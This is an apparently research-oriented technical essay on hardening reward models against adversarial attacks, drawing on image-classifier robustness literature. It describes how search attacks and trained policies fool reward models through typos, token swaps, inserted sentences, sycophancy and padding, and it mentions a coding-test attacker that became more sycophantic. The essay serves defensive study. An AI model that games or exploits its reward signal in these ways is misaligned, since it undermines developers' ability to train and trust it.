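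An attack that changes every feature by 0.06 can move the average sum from 300 to −300, but can't flip $x_0$. An attack whose changes total 2 can flip $x_0$ from 1 to −1, but can move the sum by only 2. A classifier that relies on the sum is therefore vulnerable to the first attack, and one that relies on $x_0$ is vulnerable to the second. Tramèr and Boneh showed that no classifier can have an average error below 50% across the two attacks, which is the error rate of always giving the same answer.

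Reward models may face a similar choice. If a reward model relies on one strong cue, such as a final answer in the expected format, a single edit can fool it. If it adds up many weak cues of style, it will resist single edits, but a policy can shift all the cues slightly in every response. Real data are more complicated than this task, and a reward model may be able to use features that survive both kinds of change.

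### Attacks left out of training

Developers can't list every attack in advance. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, therefore reserved six attacks for testing only, including elastic warping, fog, snow and changes to an image's JPEG compression. They scored each network by its accuracy as a percentage of the best accuracy that training against the same attack achieved, taken over six attack strengths. On a 100-class set of photographs, some of the results were:

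| Training | Score against the per-pixel attack | Average score against six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Per-pixel attack, limit 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Per-pixel attack, limit 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Per-pixel attack, limit 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Euclidean attack, limit 2,400 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| Both attacks, limits 16 and 4,800 | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Adversarial training transferred only partly to unseen attacks, and stronger training against the per-pixel attack eventually made the transfer worse. A developer who tested with only that attack would have picked the network trained at a limit of 16, which was worse against unseen attacks than the one trained at 4. Training on two attacks took twice as much computation as training on the Euclidean attack alone and added almost nothing.

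AugMix, a method that trains on random mixtures of simple image edits without searching for harmful ones, also helped. It raised another network's average score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy.

Later work has improved average robustness more than worst-case robustness. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. In the worst case, all 16 did worse than random guessing. Against three kinds of norm limit at once, *RAMP* (2024) reached 53.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. *S2O* (2026) improved on RAMP's method by also regularizing the network's weights.

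How a developer combines the attacks also matters. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, fine-tuned an already robust network on one attack type after another. Across all the attack types, the losses in robust accuracy outweighed the gains. Training on norm-bounded attacks helped against most distortions such as fog and blur, but training on most of those distortions weakened resistance to norm-bounded attacks.

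Mixing 21 attack types throughout training, with only one attack per step, raised average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 51.8%. The best method that used all 21 at every step reached 52.1% but took about 20 times as long.

Patching a reward model whenever developers find a new exploit could fail in the same way as one-at-a-time training. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) also found that fine-tuning on each new attack does not guarantee robustness to all of them. To address this, it proposes penalizing how far an attack can move the network's outputs.

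### Five ways to train a reward model

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin carried out a similar study of transfer for reward models in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They started from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, trained reward models on two public sets of preference data, and compared five additions to the usual training:

1. String edits insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.
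2. Gradient-guided swaps replace tokens with others that the reward model's gradients suggest will raise the score.
3. Embedding perturbations apply a single step of PGD to the vectors that represent the tokens. The altered vectors need not correspond to any real text.
4. Inserted text adds an unrelated sentence from a web page or Wikipedia.
5. Paraphrases come from another language model, which rewrites each response without changing its meaning.

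For string edits, gradient-guided swaps and inserted text, the researchers made an altered version $\tilde y$ of each response $y$ and added a squared hinge penalty to the usual loss:

$$w\,\max\big(0,\ r_\theta(x,\tilde y) - r_\theta(x,y)\big)^2$$

If the alteration raises the score by 0.5, the penalty is $0.25w$. If it lowers the score, the penalty is zero, so the reward model can still give a response a lower score for typos. Paraphrase training penalizes a difference between the two scores in either direction. For embedding perturbations, the researchers added the ordinary loss on the altered vectors to the loss on the originals.

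Unlike Adv-RM, the hinge penalty doesn't need a second reward model to determine which response is worse. It relies only on the assumption that a typo, a token swap or an irrelevant sentence doesn't improve a response, which is nearly always true. But it can train the reward model only on alterations for which this assumption holds.

The combined method used every alteration except paraphrases, which had given little protection. It applied embedding perturbations to every response, plus one of the other three alterations, picked at random for each response.

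### How well the protection transferred

Tamber and colleagues tested the reward models on 100 prompts, each with one chosen response and three rejected ones. All the reward models ranked these correctly before the attacks. An attack then edited a rejected response until it outscored the chosen one. The search ran for up to 512 steps, scoring 256 edited versions at each step and keeping the best 16, so it could score more than 130,000 versions of one response.

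One of the search attacks had no counterpart in training. It used a separate language model to suggest replacement words that fit the context, so its edited text was more readable than that of the other attacks. The test with inserted sentences added irrelevant sentences to the chosen response and counted any rise in score as a success.

The table gives attack success rates for training at medium strength, with the average number of steps in parentheses.

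| Training | String edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| String edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Embedding perturbations | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Inserted text | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
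| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Training against one kind of token-level edit gave some protection against the others, but much less against inserted sentences. Only training on inserted text nearly eliminated successful attacks of that kind. Training on embedding perturbations, the method most similar to standard adversarial training for images, gave weak protection against every kind of attack. At low and high perturbation strengths, it even raised the success rate of inserted sentences to about 4%.

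The combined reward model shows little of the competition that Tramèr and Boneh found in classifiers. Its averages were the highest for all three search attacks, and it matched the specialist on inserted sentences. Training strength mattered as well as variety. High-strength training on gradient-guided swaps alone cut the three search attacks' success rates to 30.3%, 42.0% and 89.7%, all lower than the combined method achieved at medium strength. But inserted sentences still had a success rate of 1.04%, so more strength did not make up for leaving inserted text out of training.

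The poor result for paraphrases seems to conflict with an earlier one. When Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, its accuracy on ordinary chat dropped by 8.3 points under other kinds of edit, compared with 15.9 without that training. But their hand-made edits didn't target the reward model. A search can continue until it finds an edit that works, so protection against typical edits may be of little use against a search.

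### Why the number of steps is more informative

Combined training only slightly lowered the success rate of language-model swaps, from 99.3% to 97.0%, but the average number of steps rose from 49 to 83, so the attack became considerably harder. Success rates also depend heavily on the attacker's budget, and a smaller budget would have made every reward model look more robust.

The averages count each failed attack as 512 steps. Excluding those, successful string-edit attacks took an estimated 68 steps against the ordinary reward model and 136 against the combined one. Gradient-guided swaps took about 73 and 141, and language-model swaps about 45 and 70. These estimates probably understate the improvement, because the attacks that combined training stopped were presumably the harder ones.

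The number of steps also depends on the initial gap between the two responses' scores, so it is less reliable for comparing reward models trained on different data. With that caveat, more preference data may help as much as adversarial training. Tamber and colleagues tested Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models trained on 26 million comparisons with no known adversarial training. String edits fooled its 3B model 57.3% of the time, after an average of 347 steps, a better result than the combined reward model's. But they fooled the larger 8B model 84.0% of the time, so the extra data didn't protect every model.

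### What happened to the policies

Tamber and colleagues then put the scores of the 8B reward models on a common scale and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as a policy against them, with KL coefficients of 0.01 and 0.02. Policies trained against the combined reward models tended to have lower KL divergence per token from the reference policy, and high-strength training reduced it further.

Lower divergence is what one would expect if the policy found fewer exploits worth their penalty. It would also result from a reward model that failed to reward real improvements, so the quality of the responses matters. Gemini 3 Flash, acting as the judge, compared responses to 1,774 prompts in both orders on a scale from −2 to 2. Compared with the policy before training, the average score was:

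| Reward model | $\beta = 0.01$ | $\beta = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +0.29 | +0.21 |
| Combined, medium strength | +0.34 | +0.32 |
| Combined, high strength | +0.34 | +0.32 |

In direct comparisons at $\beta = 0.02$, the policy trained on the medium-strength reward model won 46.1% of the time, lost 39.9%, and tied the rest. Its average advantage was 0.10 points, compared with 0.07 at $\beta = 0.01$. Both differences were statistically significant.

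Better accuracy might explain part of the gain, because the medium-strength reward model was also slightly better on ordinary comparisons. It can't easily explain the whole gain, since the high-strength model was hardly more accurate than the ordinary one but produced policies as good as the medium-strength model's. However, no human raters checked the responses, and a judge model may share some of the reward models' biases.

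### Why a small gain in the worst case can matter

Policies benefited from the reward model even though a search can fool it 97% of the time. The search can test thousands of edits to one bad response, while a policy has to learn behaviors that raise its score across many prompts. Each behavior must also increase the reward by more than it increases the KL penalty.

Suppose the reference policy has a bad habit in 1% of its responses, and the habit raises the score by 0.3. With $\beta = 0.05$, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the habit by $e^{0.3/0.05}$, or about 400, so the habit appears in 80% of responses. If hardening halves the advantage to 0.15, the odds rise about 20-fold, and the habit appears in 17% of responses. By contrast, a search that needs to close a fixed gap in scores could still succeed after the same hardening by making twice as many edits.

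String edits and gradient-guided swaps needed twice as many steps, which would be consistent with each edit gaining half as much on average if the gap to close stayed the same. However, policies rarely produce typos or scrambled tokens. Fluent word swaps are closer to what a policy can write, and robustness to them improved least. Training on inserted text more likely helped by teaching the reward model not to reward irrelevant additions, which would reduce what a policy gains from padding. This is a guess, because Tamber and colleagues didn't train policies on reward models hardened by a single method.

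Wu and colleagues' results also suggest that a reward model's resistance to a search for attacks is a poor guide to how much a policy will benefit from it. Training on paraphrases was among the weakest defenses against Tamber and colleagues' attacks. Yet when Wu and colleagues used a paraphrase-trained reward model for alignment, the aligned policy's outputs won up to 59% of comparisons with those of a policy aligned using an ordinary reward model.

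### Choosing a training mix

The most valuable examples are probably exploits that earlier policies produced, because another policy starting from the same reference policy is likely to produce them too. The hinge penalty can't replace these examples. Flattery and confident errors are fluent and relevant, so training against them requires pairs in which a person or a reliable check has identified the worse response.

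A developer should look for kinds of generated alterations that don't already protect against one another. Gradient-guided swaps and inserted text are a good pair to start with, because training on swaps also gave substantial protection against string edits, but only training on inserted text protected against inserted sentences. String edits take so little compute that they are worth keeping anyway. The case for embedding perturbations is weaker, and a developer can decide whether to keep them by retraining without them and comparing the resulting policies.

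Some transfer between more meaningful exploits is also possible. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, an attacker trained only to game coding tests became 22.5% more sycophantic without being rewarded for it. As described earlier, defending against either sycophancy or length bias also helped against the other, but that is no reason to leave a known exploit out of the mix.

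The developer should then train on all the chosen kinds of attack together. Sampling one alteration per response keeps the compute down, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that it sacrifices little robustness. Some responses should contain two alterations at once, such as an irrelevant sentence and a few word swaps, because a policy can combine exploits and the blended attacks on classifiers were stronger than either attack alone. When a new exploit turns up, the developer should keep the old ones in the training data.

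### Choosing which attacks to hold back

Testing a reward model on new examples of an attack it was trained against is too easy, so the developer should hold out whole kinds of attack. In Tamber and colleagues' work, language-model swaps served as the held-out attack, and they succeeded against the combined reward model 97.0% of the time, much more often than the other two searches. The held-out attacks also need to work differently from the training attacks. String edits would be an easy test for a reward model trained on gradient-guided swaps, because much of the protection from that training carries over to string edits.

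For a reward model that will train a policy, fluent word swaps are a sensible attack to hold out for testing. Another option is an attacker trained by reinforcement learning on the score alone, as in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. Unlike Adv-RM's attacker, it is not trained to avoid exploits that two reward models share. The developer could also leave one known exploit, such as sycophancy, out of the training pairs and check whether policies still learn it.

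The developer should run each attack at several strengths. Kang and colleagues found that a network trained on the Euclidean attack seemed to resist elastic warping when the distortion was small but failed when it was larger. If the developer uses the test results to choose between training mixes, the chosen mix will partly fit the reserved attacks, so the final test needs a kind of attack that played no part in that choice.

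## Deciding how much adversarial training to do

A developer who has chosen a mix of attacks still has to decide how many adversarial examples to generate and how long to train on them. Training for longer seldom makes a network worse on new data in ordinary deep learning, but it often does in adversarial training of image classifiers, where the network can lose much of the robustness it had gained.

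### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and tested the network throughout training. They report robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy. On the test images it fell to 43.2% shortly after the 100th pass through the data, when the training schedule first reduced the size of the updates. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the network's loss on attacked training images kept falling. They named this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried:

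| Dataset | Limit per pixel (of 255 levels) | Best robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping a copy of the network from before the decline. TRADES, a 2019 method that many regarded as a substantial improvement on PGD training, had a reported robust error of 43.4%, but that figure came from an early copy of the network. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust error was 50.6%. Plain PGD training with early stopping, using the same network design and the same attack, reached 42.3%. They concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the recent gains from newer algorithms. It is easy to make the same mistake with reward models by stopping only the new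 method early, so a fair test of a hardening method has to let the baseline stop at its best point too.

A small validation set is enough to choose the stopping point without using the test images. Using a smaller network, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and stopped when robust error on those was lowest. This gave a robust error of 46.9% on the test images, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint from the whole run. Other standard remedies for overfitting did worse when training ran to the end. Robust error was 55.2% with a penalty on large weights, 49.1% with blended pairs of images and 48.8% with patches of each image masked out. Larger networks were more robust, but they overfitted too. The only addition that clearly improved on early stopping was 500,000 extra images labeled by another classifier, which reduced robust error to 40.2%, but only when combined with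 early stopping.

Clean accuracy does not show when further adversarial training is reducing robustness. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, compared the most robust checkpoint of a CIFAR-10 network with the final one. Robust accuracy fell from 52.6% to 44.9% while clean accuracy rose from 83.8% to 84.8%, so a developer choosing by clean accuracy would have picked the less robust one.

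### Competing explanations

Dong, Xu and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to memorized labels. Training normally treats each label as certain, but some images lie close to the boundary between two classes, and an attack can make them ambiguous. The network should assign such an image's label less confidence, but late in training it memorizes the label with full confidence, which distorts its predictions on other images. Two observations support this account. Robust overfitting didn't occur when the attack was weak, and images ranked similarly in difficulty for two networks trained from different random starting points, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

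Their remedy, temporal ensembling, keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each image and penalizes new predictions that differ from it. The penalty makes it harder for the network to become suddenly certain about an ambiguous image. Temporal ensembling reduced the gap between the best and final robust accuracy from 7.7 points to 1.0 and raised the best from 52.6% to 55.8%.

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, traced robust overfitting to particular training examples. They ranked images by how often the network classified the attacked version correctly during training. The lowest-ranked images looked ambiguous, though few were mislabeled. Robust overfitting disappeared when they removed the lowest-ranked images, about 30% of CIFAR-10, and trained again with PGD, but it remained when they removed images at random. The low-ranked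 images were useful in ordinary training, where the lower-ranked half of the data produced a more accurate network than the upper half.

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion. They measured the network's loss on the attacked version of each image and found that removing images with a large loss at the 100th pass didn't prevent robust overfitting, but removing those with a small loss did. The harmful images were mostly ones whose loss became small after the 100th pass. Yu and colleagues suggest that the attack on these images no longer challenges the network, so training on them does more harm than good. Their remedy raises the loss on any image where it falls below a set minimum.

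These accounts may disagree less than they seem to, because an ambiguous image that the network memorizes late in training would also start with a large loss and end with a small one. But memorization doesn't easily explain why removing the large-loss images didn't help, unless an image's loss at a single moment doesn't reliably indicate whether it is ambiguous. The cause is still unsettled, but in all three accounts the damage occurs when the network fits certain attacked training examples too closely, and remedies that limit this fit seem to work.

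Memorization is the most worrying explanation for reward models because preference labels are so noisy. The usual loss treats every recorded judgment as certain, and the reward model can always lower its loss on a pair by widening the gap between the two scores. A developer could instead train toward a probability $q$ that the chosen response is better:

$$-q\log\sigma(g) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-g)$$

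Here $g$ is the gap between the scores. This loss is lowest when $g = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, so with $q = 0.9$, widening the gap beyond about 2.2 points no longer lowers the loss. Label smoothing, the equivalent for classifiers, helped less than temporal ensembling in Dong, Xu and colleagues' comparison. With label smoothing, the final robust accuracy was still 4.8 percentage points below the best. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber and colleagues took a related precaution with a dataset that records how strong each preference was, giving weak preferences less weight in training.

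### How much data robustness takes

Robust overfitting comes partly from having too little data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one, whatever the training algorithm or type of model.

In one simple task, a classifier needs more training examples to withstand attacks than to classify ordinary inputs accurately. Suppose each input consists of 10,000 numbers. Each number averages +1 or −1, in a fixed pattern that reverses between the two classes, and has noise with a standard deviation of 5. The classifier reverses the signs of the training examples from the second class, averages all the examples, and uses the averages as its weights. With one training example, the weights contain large errors, but these mostly cancel out on an ordinary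 input, and the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each number by up to 0.5 can align every change with the corresponding weight, so the errors add up instead of canceling, and accuracy drops to almost zero. With ten training examples, the errors are smaller, and accuracy under the same attack is above 99%.

Schmidt and colleagues analyzed a version of this task in which inputs with more numbers are also noisier. According to the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), they showed that when each input contains $d$ numbers, a linear classifier needs a constant number of examples to be accurate, but the number it needs to be robust grows with $\sqrt{d}$. They also found a similar gap on real image datasets.

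Researchers have since met much of this need with synthetic images. The leaderboard RobustBench tests defended classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 levels per pixel, Mądry and colleagues' network has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. A 2019 network that also learned from unlabeled images reached 59.53%. The record as of April 2026 is 73.71%, which Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) set in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by adding 300 million synthetic images. The ten highest entries all used synthetic images or built on a network that had.

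Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how much further this approach could go. They fitted the results of hundreds of training runs to a formula for the loss:

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

$N$ is the number of parameters in the network, $D$ is the number of training images, and $E$ is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. $B$ and $E$ depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. $\beta$ here is a fitted exponent, not the weight of a KL penalty.

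According to the formula, the previous record holder, a network with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same total compute, beat it by about a point. The best way to spend extra compute depends on the quality of the generated images. With the best generators, developers should increase the network's size and the number of images at about the same rate. With the worst generator, they should spend most of the extra compute on a larger network, because more poor images add little.

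The researchers predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited real images. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ computing operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the record network used.

Some of the remaining errors come from invalid test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labeled the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled the record network. The team judged that 727 of them, or 28%, no longer fitted their original labels. In 39% of these cases, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, such as confidently seeing a different animal. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5%. The human panel was small, but the same problem is likely to affect reward models. As a reward model becomes harder to fool, a growing share of the "successful" attacks on it should be responses that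 the gold reward has scored incorrectly. Training on those would make the reward model worse, so human checks become more valuable in later rounds.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Robustness and accuracy can conflict even with unlimited data. In Tramèr and Boneh's task from the previous section, a classifier that resists small shifts in every feature must rely on the one strong feature. If that feature is right 95% of the time, the classifier's accuracy is limited to 95%, even though the weak features together would give 99.9% on ordinary inputs. Tsipras and colleagues had used a similar task in 2019 to argue that ordinary and adversarial training favor different features.

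TRADES makes the tradeoff adjustable. It minimizes

$$\sum_i \Big\{ L\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + w \max_{x_i' \in S(x_i)} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_i')\big) \Big\}$$

The first term measures errors on ordinary images. The second measures how much an attack can change the network's predicted probabilities, whether or not those were right before the attack. A larger $w$ puts more weight on stable predictions and less on correct ones. Tamber and colleagues' hinge penalty for reward models works similarly.

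RobustBench shows how the cost has developed:

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The early defenses lowered clean accuracy by eight to ten points, while the record network is only about one point below the ordinary network in the table. That comparison understates the loss, because the record network is much larger and was trained on far more data. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best clean accuracy of any classifier at about 100%, and by that standard the loss is closer to six points. Still, more data improved both clean and robust accuracy, so much of the early loss was avoidable. Dong, Liu and Shang's experiments also suggest this, since adversarial and ordinary training produced similar clean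 accuracy when they used only the higher-ranked images.

### Do reward models face the same tradeoff?

So far, adversarial training has barely changed the benchmark accuracy of reward models. As noted earlier, Adv-RM raised the overall RewardBench score by less than a point, although the gain on hard chat comparisons was nearly three points. Tamber and colleagues' average accuracy on two benchmarks also moved by less than a point:

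| Training | 3B reward model | 8B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.3% | 66.9% |
| Combined, medium strength | 62.9% | 67.8% |
| Combined, high strength | 62.9% | 67.1% |

Both groups of researchers made choices that could have hidden a tradeoff. Bukharin and colleagues tested their reward models every ten training steps and used RewardBench scores to select which copy to keep, so they would probably have chosen an earlier copy over one that had gained robustness but lost accuracy. Tamber and colleagues chose the medium training strength because it gave the lowest loss on held-out ordinary comparisons. They then looked for low and high strengths whose loss was still below the ordinary reward model's, which ruled out any strength that clearly raised the loss. They tuned these strengths on the 3B model and reused them on the 8B model, where high strength raised the loss only from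 0.157 to 0.158.

High-strength training on string edits alone cut that attack's success rate from 93.3% to 29.7%, so the training was not simply too weak. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 63.3% to 63.6%. Accuracy probably held up because typos and duplicated words are not signs of a good response, so a reward model loses no useful information when it stops rewarding them. The tradeoff between robustness and accuracy should appear only when an attacker can reverse a feature that also predicts quality, as attacks on image classifiers do.

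Fluent word swaps are more likely to do this, because they can change what a response appears to say. But combined training hardly reduced their success rate, and with so little robustness gained, we can't conclude much from the lack of a downside. On present evidence, reward models don't face the tradeoff for edits that are irrelevant to quality. Nobody has trained them hard enough against the more dangerous exploits to know whether they face it there.

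Length is a good feature for testing whether adversarial training lowers accuracy, because it carries some information about quality. But benchmark accuracy can fall even if the reward model judges content just as well as before. If the benchmark's preferred responses are longer or better formatted, as with the boxed answers in RewardBench, a reward model that stops using those cues will score lower. To check whether the model has become worse at judging content, the developer can also measure accuracy on pairs of responses with similar length and formatting.

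### When more adversarial pairs hurt

Something like robust overfitting has occurred in Adv-RM. In a synthetic setting, Bukharin and colleagues trained reward models on different numbers of adversarial pairs, then trained policies against each model. The policies did best with about 1,000 pairs and worse with more. The researchers suspect that the pairs are so similar that a reward model trained on many of them overfits. On real preference data, two rounds of attack and retraining gave the best policies, and further rounds added almost nothing.

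It is too early to call this decline robust overfitting, despite the resemblance. Rice and colleagues trained for longer on the same images, whereas Bukharin and colleagues added examples and trained for a single pass. In classifiers, adding data counteracts robust overfitting. PGD also creates a new attack on the current network at every training step, while Adv-RM's pairs stay fixed throughout each round. The decline was also in the quality of the final policies, not in the reward model's resistance to new attacks.

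Other explanations are possible. Adding adversarial pairs reduces the share of training spent on ordinary comparisons, so the reward model may learn less about what makes a good response. More pairs also bring more wrong labels. Adv-RM's pairs may bias the reward model against unusual responses, and adding more of them could strengthen that bias.

The two effects might still have a common cause. If an attacker keeps writing the same kind of response, 5,000 of its pairs may contain little more information than 1,000, and one pass over them would be similar to five passes over the smaller set. Researchers could help settle the question with two experiments, one that increases the number of passes over the same 1,000 pairs and one that keeps to a single pass but adds pairs from several attackers. If resistance to new exploits fell in the first experiment and rose in the second, reward models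 would show much the same problem as classifiers.

Reward model training may also end too soon for the classic form to appear. Tamber and colleagues found that a single pass worked best for theirs, judging by the loss on ordinary comparisons, while the CIFAR-10 network was most robust after about 100 passes. But a reward model starts from a pretrained language model, so it may need far fewer passes to memorize its training pairs.

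### Choosing when to stop

Early stopping carries over to reward models with one change. Rice and colleagues could use held-out images and the training attack, because that was the attack they wanted the network to resist. A reward model has to resist a policy, so the developer needs a held-out attacker, chosen as in the previous section, as well as held-out prompts:

1. Before training, set aside a few hundred prompts and two held-out attacks, one for deciding when to stop and one for the final test.
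2. Save a copy of the reward model at regular intervals. Repeat the training with different numbers of adversarial pairs, such as 500, 1,000 and 2,000, and treat every saved copy as a candidate.
3. Run the held-out attack from scratch on each candidate, with the same budget each time. Responses that fooled an earlier candidate are too easy a test for a later one.
4. Have people check a sample of the successful attacks, and discard those where the response is actually good.
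5. Among the candidates with acceptable accuracy on ordinary comparisons, choose the one that best resists the held-out attack. If two are about equal, take the one with less adversarial training.

The figures in this table are invented to show how the choice might look. Each attack has 400 prompts.

| Passes over the adversarial pairs | Success rate, training attack | Success rate, held-out attack | Accuracy on ordinary pairs |
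|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 90% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 60% | 72% | 80.4% |
| 2 | 35% | 61% | 80.3% |
| 3 | 20% | 64% | 80.5% |
| 5 | 8% | 75% | 80.9% |

Five passes gives the best results on the training attack and on ordinary accuracy, but two passes gives the best result on the held-out attack. With 400 prompts, a success rate of 61% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the difference between two and three passes could be chance. The rise to 75% is too large to be explained by chance. The developer should keep the copy from the second pass and, if its resistance isn't good enough, look for more varied attacks instead of training for longer on the same ones.

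Bukharin and colleagues stopped adversarial training when their own attack no longer worked. In the invented example, that rule would keep the developer training past five passes, long after the held-out attack had begun to succeed more often. The rule did no obvious harm in Bukharin and colleagues' experiments, where two rounds also produced the best policies, but they could confirm this only by training a policy after each round.

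The held-out attack needs a large budget, or every candidate may look safe. Tamber and colleagues showed this with a model that had been trained at high strength on string edits and that finds relevant passages for a search query. An attack that tried 64 edited versions per step for up to 128 steps succeeded 9.3% of the time. With 256 versions per step and up to 512 steps, its success rate was 78.0%.

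Large searches take a lot of compute, however. Running the gradient-guided search on one 3B reward model took Tamber and colleagues about 24 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, and the combined training took about 36 chip-hours. A developer with ten candidates could screen them all by running the full-strength search on a small number of prompts, then test the best two or three on the full set.

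## Recognizing defenses that only appear to work

A low attack success rate can mean that a model is robust, or only that the attack was a poor match for the defense. Researchers defending image classifiers often mistook the second for the first, and published strong results for defenses that others then broke by adjusting the attack. Several methods for hardening reward models resemble these failed defenses. The resemblance suggests what to check in the evidence for these methods, but it doesn't prove that they fail, because a policy in training is a different kind of attacker.

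### Defensive distillation and reward-head editing

Defensive distillation trains a second network on the class probabilities that a first network produces, instead of the original labels. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, found that it stopped adversarial examples from both the attack in the original evaluation and the fast gradient sign method. The defense had reportedly cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. But Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced three attacks that succeeded every time, with or without distillation.

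*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that the earlier results had a numerical cause. A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns one raw score per class into probabilities, and distillation makes those raw scores much larger. With two classes, the probability is the logistic function of the gap between the scores. The slope of this function is about 0.00005 at a gap of 10 and about $10^{-87}$ at a gap of 200. 32-bit arithmetic rounds the second value to zero, so an attack that follows the gradient has no direction to move in. Dividing both scores by 20 restores the gradient without changing which class wins. With a similar correction and two other small changes, a standard attack fooled a distilled digit classifier on 96.4% of images. Distillation had disabled the attack researchers used to measure robustness without making the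 network harder to fool.

*HARVE* also changes how a network's last layer uses its features, and its evidence also comes from examples that existed before the defense. The method applies to reward models that compute a score as $w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the final hidden state (the list of values just before the output) and $w$ is a list of weights. For each kind of exploit, *HARVE* starts with pairs in which the reward model prefers the bad response and averages the difference between the two hidden states. This gives a direction associated with that exploit. The method then edits the weights, without any further training:

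$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

Here $P$ projects onto the space that the exploit directions span, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. For any direction $v$ in that space,

$$w_{\text{new}} \cdot v = (1-\alpha)\, w \cdot v$$

With $\alpha = 1$, moving along $v$ no longer affects the score. The researchers chose $\alpha$ separately for eight reward models, with values from 1.10 to 2.50. At 2.50, the edited model penalizes the pattern 1.5 times as strongly as it used to reward it, which might create an exploit in the opposite direction. The exploit directions partly overlapped with a direction for polish and elaboration (average cosine similarity 0.40), so a strong edit could lead a reward model to favor curt responses.

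The edit made the reward models prefer the good response 15 to 36 percentage points more often on the kinds of exploit it targeted. GRM Llama 3.2 3B, for example, went from 46.5% to 82.9%. On other kinds of exploit, five of the eight models improved and three got worse by less than two points. Editing worked better on the targeted exploits than fine-tuning the reward models on the same examples.

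However, the researchers did not train a policy against the edited models or use them to select responses, so no optimizer has searched for outputs that they score too highly. The edit removes at most four directions from a hidden state with a thousand or more dimensions, and every direction orthogonal to those affects the score exactly as before. The result shows that *HARVE* can correct known errors without much compute, but it gives little reason to expect that a policy won't find others.

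### Detectors

A system can try to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, studied ten detectors from seven papers and broke them all. Many missed adversarial examples even when the attacker didn't know which defense was in use. The others failed once the attacker used a loss function that accounted for the detector. Researchers had thought certain properties were inherent in adversarial examples, but those properties were specific to the examples they had tested.

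The auditing method described earlier, from *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, anticipates this problem by training its detector, the auditor, against an attacker. From the reward model's final hidden state, the auditor estimates the probability $A$ that a response is genuinely good. The attacker earns

$$r(x,y) + 0.5 \ln A$$

minus a KL penalty. If the auditor gives a response a probability of 0.05, the attacker loses 1.5 points, but at a probability of 0.9 it loses only 0.05. The two take turns learning. A store of up to 1,000 earlier exploits that the auditor failed to catch helps keep it from forgetting old tricks while it learns new ones.

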